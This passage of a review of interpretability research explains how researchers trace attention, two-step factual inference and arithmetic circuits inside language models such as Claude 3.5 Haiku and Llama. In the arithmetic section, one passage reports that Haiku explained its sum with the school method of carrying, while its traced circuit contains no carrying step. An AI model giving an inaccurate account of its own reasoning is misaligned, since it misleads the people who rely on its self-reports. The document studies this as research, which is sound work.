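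The method also gave an unexpected result when the researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question fitted, and another set did so when it didn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

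These explanations are still incomplete. A head's attention to a token depends on how that token's score compares with the scores of other tokens. With only two tokens, a score of 3 gets about 95% of the attention if the other score is 0, but about 5% if it is 6. Kamath and colleagues can calculate all the scores but have no automatic way to identify which of the other tokens matter. To work out which heads carry an edge, they also replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream, which made edges through MLP layers nonlinear. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes hid much of how the "correct answer" features arose.

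Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Their method looks for small, interpretable subspaces in which queries and keys match.

### Models trained to have readable circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train models whose circuits are simple enough to read without a replacement model. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

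For each of 20 simple tasks, the circuit was the smallest set of parts found that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits of the same accuracy in ordinary models with similar prediction loss. Removing the circuit alone severely damaged performance.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP neuron detects either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark. This circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges explains why the head attends where it does.

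Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake even without pruning, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is unusually good evidence for a circuit because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure on inputs outside the original task.

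Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace the most capable models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

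*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the model's computations. The search rewards any set of parts that can do the task while the rest are held at their averages, so it could find a method that the full model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require a stricter test, such as a version of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other inputs that shouldn't change the result if the explanation is right.

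## Tell a two-step inference from a recalled fact

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Someone who didn't know the answer by heart would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model may do the same, or it may have stored an association directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". Many texts mention the two cities together, so it could easily have learned that association.

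Whether a model infers an answer or recalls it matters when a fact changes. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and developers edited the model to reflect this. If the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas, its answer would change to Houston. If it recalls Austin directly from Dallas, its answer would still be Austin. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) that editing basic facts will never be enough if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them.

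Both explanations predict that "Austin" will disappear if researchers remove the Dallas features, so that test can't distinguish them. Researchers can instead replace the Texas features with features for California. If the model infers Texas as an intermediate step, it should then answer "Sacramento", although the prompt still says Dallas. If the model has only a stored link between Dallas and Austin, the Texas features may still be active, since Dallas is in Texas, but replacing them shouldn't produce "Sacramento".

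### Inside the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt with an attribution graph and sorted the important features into groups. Some "capital" features respond to that exact word, and others respond to the idea in several languages. The features in the Texas group respond to various subjects connected with the state, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. A "say a capital" group promotes the names of capitals in general, while a "say Austin" group promotes that one answer.

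In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas group, with some contribution from features for the word "state". The capital features activate "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together raise the score of "Austin", directly and through the "say Austin" group. Another edge runs from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas.

To test the graph on the original model, Lindsey and colleagues set one group at a time to minus two times its normal strength:

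| Group inhibited | Most likely completions |
|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) |
| Dallas | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| Capital | Texas (66%) |
| State | Austin (91%) |

Inhibiting the Dallas features turned off the Texas and "say Austin" groups but had little effect on the "say a capital" group, so the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the capital features nearly turned off the "say a capital" group but barely changed the Texas group. Inhibiting either the Texas or the "say a capital" group cut "say Austin" to about a fifth of its normal strength and left "Austin" with a probability of 6% or less.

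General damage to the model wouldn't produce such a selective pattern. But setting the Texas group to a negative value both removes it and pushes the model away from Texas. That push could suppress "Austin" even if the direct link from Dallas would otherwise have been enough to produce it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the model normally depends on Texas.

### Swapping Texas for California

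Lindsey and colleagues next traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of California features. They went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas group and injected the California one. They did the same with four other places:

| Features injected | City in the source prompt | Injection strength | Most likely completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
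| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

This is much stronger evidence than finding a Texas feature, which might be active just because the prompt mentions a Texan city. The two-step explanation predicts a particular new answer for each swap, and random damage would be very unlikely to produce the right one five times. The model can't have learned to link Dallas with Sacramento or Constantinople, so its later layers must be able to produce a place's capital from the injected features.

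The last three swaps are less convincing because they needed eight times the original strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states fit less naturally into this circuit. Alternatively, such a strong China signal may produce "Beijing" almost regardless of the question. Researchers could check by injecting the same features into a prompt that asks for the largest river in the state containing Dallas. If the model still answered "Beijing", the swap would be weak evidence of how it finds capitals.

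The swap also doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a direct shortcut together, so there may be no single answer to which one it used. Suppose "Austin" has only one rival, the Texas path gives it a lead of 3 in the scores, and the direct path adds another 1. "Austin" then has a probability of 98%, which would fall to 95% without the direct path or 73% without the Texas path. "Austin" still wins after removing either path alone, so neither is necessary. The direct path might also be an artifact, since cross-layer transcoders can merge two steps into one.

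Like the other published successes, this one prompt doesn't show how often Haiku makes such an inference.

### The same question with neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 23 neurons they picked by hand fall into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues found. This is weaker evidence than an independent match would be, because they chose the neurons by their descriptions and already had the earlier groups to compare them with. Some neurons also fit their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

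The interventions are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" features also mattered little in Haiku.

They then tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities, varying its activation only between zero and twice its normal value. On most questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". So the model had usually identified the right state, and the result doesn't depend on a single prompt or on negative activations. But it doesn't establish that the model used the state to find the capital, because the model could have recalled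 the capital directly while also representing the state.

### Hidden steps in thousands of questions

Yang and colleagues had already looked for hidden steps on a much larger scale. They wrote 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and tested them on three sizes of Meta's 2023 LLaMA-2 models. They call the singer, Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity because he connects the two facts.

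For the first step, they used the logit lens to measure how strongly the residual stream promoted the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then took the same measurement with a different song, "Thriller". Across all such pairs, the score for the intermediate answer was higher with the matching prompt in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, where chance is 50%.

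For the second step, they nudged the residual stream x in the direction that most quickly raises the bridge entity's score R:

x′ = x + α∇R(x)

They then checked whether a tiny nudge made the model's predictions more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 61 to 65% of cases, where chance would again give 50%, and the largest model did no better than the smaller ones.

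Both tests succeeded together on up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the tests succeeded separately on 71% and 64% of prompts in that model, so they would succeed together about 45% of the time even if they were unrelated. The combined rate therefore adds almost no information beyond the two separate ones. Results also varied widely by type of question. In the largest model, both tests succeeded on more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types.

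These experiments gave early evidence of hidden steps, but the prompts allowed shortcuts. A model might answer "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" because she is famous, or because texts often mention her with the song. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) therefore also gave each model two shortened prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either.

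This filter is useful, but it can't detect a memorised answer to the full question. It may also discard real inferences, since a model that completes "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin" might still have first identified Texas as the state Dallas is in.

Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 questions and tested six models. To find the bridge entity, they copied an activation into a second prompt that makes the model describe whatever the activation represents. For example, an early-layer activation from the end of "the performer of Imagine" could lead the model to produce "John Lennon". The final answer usually became readable in later layers, at the last token of the original prompt.

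They also examined questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. They could read out the bridge entity from LLaMA 3 8B in 46% of the questions it got right and 46% of those it got wrong. Finding the bridge entity is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, which is why the California swap is valuable. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same disconnect in its review of earlier work.

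Biran and colleagues think the first step sometimes finishes too late. By the time the model has identified John Lennon, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average in correct cases and 11.9 in incorrect ones. It became readable later in incorrect cases for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

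To test this explanation, they took an activation from a later layer, put it into an earlier one and let the model continue. This method, called back-patching, gives the model another chance to use layers it has already passed. It produced the right answer in 32 to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the token. But they counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. With so many attempts, some successes may be luck. A good baseline would be how often back-patching produces some other plausible name.

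### Facts that nobody could have memorised

Filtering prompts can't rule out memorised answers, because nobody can search a model's whole training text for every way of stating a fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) discusses later work by Yang and others in which memorised answers explained most, but not all, of models' success on two-step questions. The paper avoids memorised answers by using invented facts.

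The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 such pairs of facts, training also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For another 243, training included only the separate facts, and the models were then tested on the two-step question, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

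The models recalled the separate facts and did well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Under Biran and colleagues' explanation, they should have had some success, because if models stored facts at random depths, about half the pairs would be in a usable order by luck. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12–24, but the model still failed. Storage in the wrong order therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for facts learned through fine-tuning.

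Models could combine two facts when only one was invented. After training on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, they could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. No earlier text could have contained that answer, so this is strong behavioural evidence of a two-step inference. Models also succeeded when both facts were invented but appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When they fail to combine two facts learned separately, the cause may therefore be the artificial training more than a general inability to combine facts.

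Small transformers can learn to combine separately learned facts with long enough training. Biran and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found a similar two-stage circuit in a small model trained on artificial facts until it grokked. But Balesni and colleagues caution that leading language models are trained very differently.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a year. Most models scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

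### How far recent models get without writing steps down

Larger commercial models do considerably better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models answer questions without writing out any reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT). One question asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium, which is 37, so the year is 1937. There is no reason for any text to connect rubidium with that year's winner, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

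| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Opus 4 and Gemini got their scores with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions. Filler gives a transformer more token positions to compute with, but the longest chain of computation still can't exceed its number of layers. So running out of layers can't be the only reason for the failures that filler fixed.

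Google's interface had no way to turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. Even so, Opus 4's scores are far above guessing. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do, although Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5.

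These results make it hard to argue that language models only recall answers to two-step questions. But they don't show how a model reached a particular answer, which is especially uncertain for a familiar question like the one about Dallas.

### A test plan for a new two-step claim

Suppose researchers claim that a model names the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died by first recalling that age, 86, and then finding element 86, radon. They could test the claim as follows:

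1. Write a few hundred questions of this type before looking inside the model, and keep the failures in the final count.
2. Ask for each step separately. If the model can't give Tesla's age at death, its failure on the full question says nothing about combining facts.
3. Remove half of the first step at a time, as Biran and colleagues did, and set aside questions the model still answers. Where possible, add questions that depend on one invented fact.
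4. Look for features that represent 86, and compare how often the right number appears when the model succeeds and when it fails.
5. Replace those features with features for 76, the age at which Albert Einstein died. The answer should become osmium, element 76. Start at the strength the features have in the Einstein prompt, then raise it gradually, and inject equally strong unrelated features as a control.
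6. Set the features for 86 to zero and measure how often the model still answers "radon". Then change "Tesla" to "Einstein" in the prompt while holding the number at 86. "Radon" would indicate that the path through the number is stronger, and "osmium" that a path around it is.
7. Report how many questions pass each test, and at what strengths. If the swap works on 60 of 200 questions, the claim should cover those 60 and leave the rest unexplained.

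## Work out what an arithmetic circuit computes

For the Dallas question, researchers could ask whether a model recalls "Austin" or works it out through Texas. Recall and calculation are harder to separate in addition, because a calculation can use stored answers. A pupil who adds 36 and 59 on paper recalls that 6 + 9 is 15, then combines this fact with other steps. Researchers therefore have to find out what a network has stored and how it combines the pieces.

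Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add two-digit numbers without using either a huge memorised table of sums or the longhand method that children learn at school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions both as methods that a language model might use.

### Two paths to 95

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with an attribution graph. Attention moves information about both numbers to the "=" token, where parallel paths do most of the computation.

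One path finds the last digit of the sum. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that the researchers write as "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. That feature activates another for sums ending in 5. The researchers call "_6 + _9" a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums.

Another path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. A further path has intermediate precision.

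An estimate and a last digit are enough to determine the answer if the estimate is off by less than 5. Numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart, and the one closest to 92 is 95. The model also doesn't need to carry. In the school method, the 1 carried from 6 + 9 = 15 raises the tens digit from 8 to 9. The estimate already includes that 1 because it comes from the size of the whole numbers, not just their tens digits.

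### Reading a feature from 10,000 sums

To see what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they drew a square with one number along each axis and used the colour of each point to show how active the feature was on that sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* had already used such plots for neurons. Lindsey and colleagues explain how to read them:

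| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical line | One of the two numbers |
| Diagonal line | The sum |
| Isolated point | One particular pair of numbers |
| Pattern that repeats every 10 | Last digits |
| Blurred line or patch | An approximate value |

Pairs with the same sum, such as 36 + 59, 37 + 58 and 38 + 57, lie on the same diagonal, so a diagonal means that a feature responds to the sum. The "_6 + _9" feature appears as a grid of dots 10 apart, at 6 + 9, 16 + 9, 6 + 19 and so on. It responds to the last digits in either order, so its label covers 200 of the 10,000 pairs.

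These plots cover every two-digit sum, so any false alarms and misses are visible. But they don't show what the feature does in other text.

Restricting the analysis to sums also makes the general circuit easier to read from the weights. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most of the connections made sense given the plots. The circuit therefore applies to sums other than 36 + 59.

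### Why the circuit needs a lookup step

It might seem simpler for the model to go directly from the two numbers to a feature for their sum. Ameisen and colleagues show why a transcoder feature can't do this. Its input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so:

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

Together, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both of the first two sums pass the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it. So no feature can respond to every sum of 5 and nothing else in a single step. A feature that does this needs earlier features for narrower combinations, such as "_6 + _9".

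Ameisen and colleagues think this limit applies to the model as well as to the transcoder. But a gated neuron multiplies two values, and the limit need not apply to a product. If Haiku has such neurons, the separate lookup step could partly reflect the transcoder's design.

Interventions gave good evidence that the paths are separate in the original model. Setting the last-digit features of either number to the negative of their normal values shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. Doing the same to the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but left the last digit unchanged.

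The exact answers were harder to predict. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model's output was 98, with high confidence, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the output was 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers.

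### The same entry in tables and citations

If "_6 + _9" is a reusable part, it should also be active on texts that require that sum but contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found several such texts among the examples that activated it.

The feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, where a measurement had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it ended at minute 45. It was also active in a table of business costs that rose by about $9,000 a month, just before $35,820, which came after $26,880.

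The "_6 + _9" feature was also active in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and 36 + 1959 adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In the graph for this citation, the feature and others from the simple sums work together with features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0.

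Lindsey and colleagues tested this by giving Haiku the start of the citation, up to the first digit of the year:

| Intervention | Most likely years |
|---|---|
| None | 1995 (98.6%) |
| Suppress "_6 + _9" | 1997 (54.8%), 1993 (22.2%) |
| Replace "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" | 1998 (66.6%), 1995 (18.2%) |

Because 9 + 9 is 18, the replacement should have changed the last digit from 5 to 8, and it did. This is strong evidence that later layers use the entry the same way in a citation as in a sum. The researchers injected the new feature at its normal strength, whereas some swaps in the Dallas prompt needed eight times that. Suppressing the entry left the prediction in the 1990s, as we'd expect if a separate path supplies the rough size.

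This was a single citation, and Lindsey and colleagues don't say how often the feature is active in text that doesn't require that sum. They also don't explain how the model determines that a citation requires addition and which numbers to add.

### When 9 is not the final answer

Sometimes a sum is only a step towards the answer. Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the attribution graph, a lookup feature for 4 + 5 produces 9, and another for 3 × 9 produces 27.

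The 4 + 5 feature also pushes the model to output "9", which would be right if the expression ended there. Other features respond to expressions in which a sum is about to be multiplied. They strengthen both lookup features and activate a feature that represents 9 as an intermediate result. The model can therefore use the same stored sum as an answer or as an input to the next step.

The graph doesn't fully explain why the model avoids saying "9". The intermediate-result feature lowers the score of "9" only weakly, and the strongest inputs that lower it come from error nodes. The evidence here is also weaker than for the citation because it comes from a graph and no swap has tested it. Replacing the feature for 4 + 5 with one for 4 + 4 should change the answer to 24.

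### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got the answer. Its explanation was the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. When they traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as for the sum alone, so it hadn't switched to the school method for the chat.

The explanation is partly right, since the circuit uses a stored result for 6 + 9. But the graph contains no carrying step. There could be one in the error nodes, although the estimate and the last digit are enough to give 95 without carrying.

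Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues studied the neurons of four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model short problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as "226 − 68 =", and used patching to find which of its parts mattered.

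A few attention heads carried information to the last token, and middle and later MLP layers produced the answer. With everything outside this circuit held at its average, the circuit for Llama3-8B kept 96% of the model's performance. Performance here means the score of the right answer relative to the highest-scoring answer, on problems the full model got right, rather than accuracy. The result shows where the calculation happens more than how it works.

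The researchers then found that about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough for each operation. One neuron was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to, for instance, an even first number or a particular last digit. A program matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. It counted a match when the problems that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped enough with those the rule covers.

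Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. A stronger test was to remove neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules did apply brought accuracy close to zero.

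Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", each of which slightly boosts the right answer, rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer a slightly weaker total boost. The researchers had expected wrong answers when too few heuristics applied to a problem.

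*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied the same classification to three Llama models, with problems written in symbols, words and code. The neurons shared across the three formats mostly followed similar rules in each, although agreement was lower for division.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began by studying how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these correctly.

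They found that the residual stream for a number a is close to a fixed matrix C multiplied by this list:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first item places the number on a line. Each period T places it on a circle that repeats every T steps. For example, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also use that word for the line combined with all four circles.

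To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they started with a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. The real activations raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from only the nine values in the list raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

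"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies add with a version of the Clock, the rotation method found in small networks that learned modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices that represent a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it.

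GPT-J still answered 80% of the addition problems a + b correctly when Kantamneni and Tegmark held all but about 1% of its neurons at their average values. When they then replaced the inputs to that 1% with fitted periodic functions of a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the circles, but it doesn't establish rotation. The researchers could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, which would distinguish the Clock from other methods. They also found that the helix for a + b had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they accepted that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

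### Do the accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes research on addition as divided into two camps, one that sees an algorithm and one that sees heuristics. But the same unit can fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron adds two waves of period 10:

input = cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10)

For 36 + 59, both waves are at their peak and the input is 2. For 37 + 59, the input is about 1.81. With a threshold of 1.9, the neuron is active only when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. In a plot of all 10,000 sums, the neuron would look like a stored entry for 6 + 9, although its input consists entirely of waves.

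The wider accounts also broadly match. A circle of period 10 gives the last digit of the sum, while the line and the circle of period 100 give its rough size. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. But some important features in Haiku respond to sums that begin with certain digits, which these waves can't describe.

The accounts disagree about whether the rules form a system. Nikankin and colleagues describe them as unrelated, whereas rotation requires neurons with the same period to work together. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from a study of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

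To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could move six steps around it. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Across such questions, it gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and it never answered with a month. The method also recovered the right sum in 63% of cases where the model had named the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October.

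They then found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP layer, that do much of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

These neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 2, the last digit of 22. No single neuron gives the answer. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring number.

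An "odd or even" neuron is a typical heuristic, but here it is also part of a coordinated system. For this model, the two accounts mostly describe the same neurons at different levels, and the rules are not "unrelated". The reuse across months and hours resembles Haiku's use of "_6 + _9" in citations, though the two models may not share a mechanism.

The evidence still doesn't prove that the model uses the Clock. Rotation requires multiplying a value from one number by a value from the other. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons do this, reading one number through their gate and the other through their second input. But on plain sums, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both inputs. Feucht and colleagues also had to amplify the circles tenfold to steer the answers, which suggests that other signals matter too.

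Finding a circle is weak evidence of which algorithm a model uses, since Llama represents the months in a circle but doesn't use that circle to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds wave patterns in the number representations of all the language models it examines. But when models learn from scratch to add numbers that each fit in one token, several strategies work, and the learned representations vary with the training method.

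Feucht and colleagues tested plain addition only on numbers up to 100, so *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes too far in calling Llama's circuit a truly general and reliable algorithm. The 28 neurons alone also did worst when both numbers were large, probably because the selection missed some neurons with long periods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of a related task, makes the more cautious point that heuristics and exact calculation can coexist in one model.

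Haiku's circuit for 36 + 59 shows no carrying, but other models may well carry in longer sums. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues on long addition, where wrong answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary. The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects the steps it needs. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B receives each digit as a separate token, so it must first assemble the digits into a number.

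## Swap parts to see whether they recombine

When Lindsey and colleagues swapped one stored sum for another in a citation, the last digit of the year changed as predicted. This shows that researchers can swap one part of Haiku's computation in one place. If a model answers by combining separate parts, the same swap should work in combinations the researchers haven't examined.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Human language is systematic because people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. No native speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where someone could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's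 cat is on Granny's mat.

They explained this by proposing that the two sentences about John and the girl consist of the same parts, as do the corresponding thoughts. They concluded that the mind is not a neural network of the kind then under discussion, but accepted that a network could implement a system with such parts. Experiments can test whether training has produced these parts in a language model.

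Vocabulary is different, because people learn words largely one by one. As Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". So a model that lacks the French word for "shallow" hasn't failed a test of systematicity.

### A grid of combinations

Suppose researchers ask a model for the antonym, synonym or comparative of ten adjectives in three languages, which makes 90 combinations. They could use ten English antonym prompts to find features for the adjectives, and one more prompt each to find features for the other two operations and the other two languages. These 14 prompts leave 76 combinations that they didn't use to find features. For each one, the researchers swap the relevant features in an existing prompt and check whether the model gives the predicted answer.

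Researchers should list the acceptable answers beforehand and use the same controls as for two-step questions. Some combinations require two or three swaps at once. If each swap worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, three together would work only 73% of the time, so researchers should score single and multiple swaps separately.

This grid can't test whether the model represents which part plays which role. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a system that represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" as an unordered set of features: John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as the people affected, plus loving and hating. The same set fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A transformer's features are active at particular token positions, which might distinguish the roles, but researchers would need prompts with reversed roles to test this.

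### Antonyms in English, French and Chinese

Lindsey and colleagues tested a small part of such a grid. They gave Haiku the unfinished sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese, and traced each answer. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness. Other features responded to the language, partly from the style of the opening quotation mark, and helped select a word in that language.

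The groups the researchers labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The first figure is probably too high as a measure of how much of the circuit the languages share, because an active feature may have little influence on the answer. The second may be too low, because pruning can remove a feature that falls just below the threshold in one language.

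The researchers then changed the operation, the adjective (which they call the operand) and the language separately.

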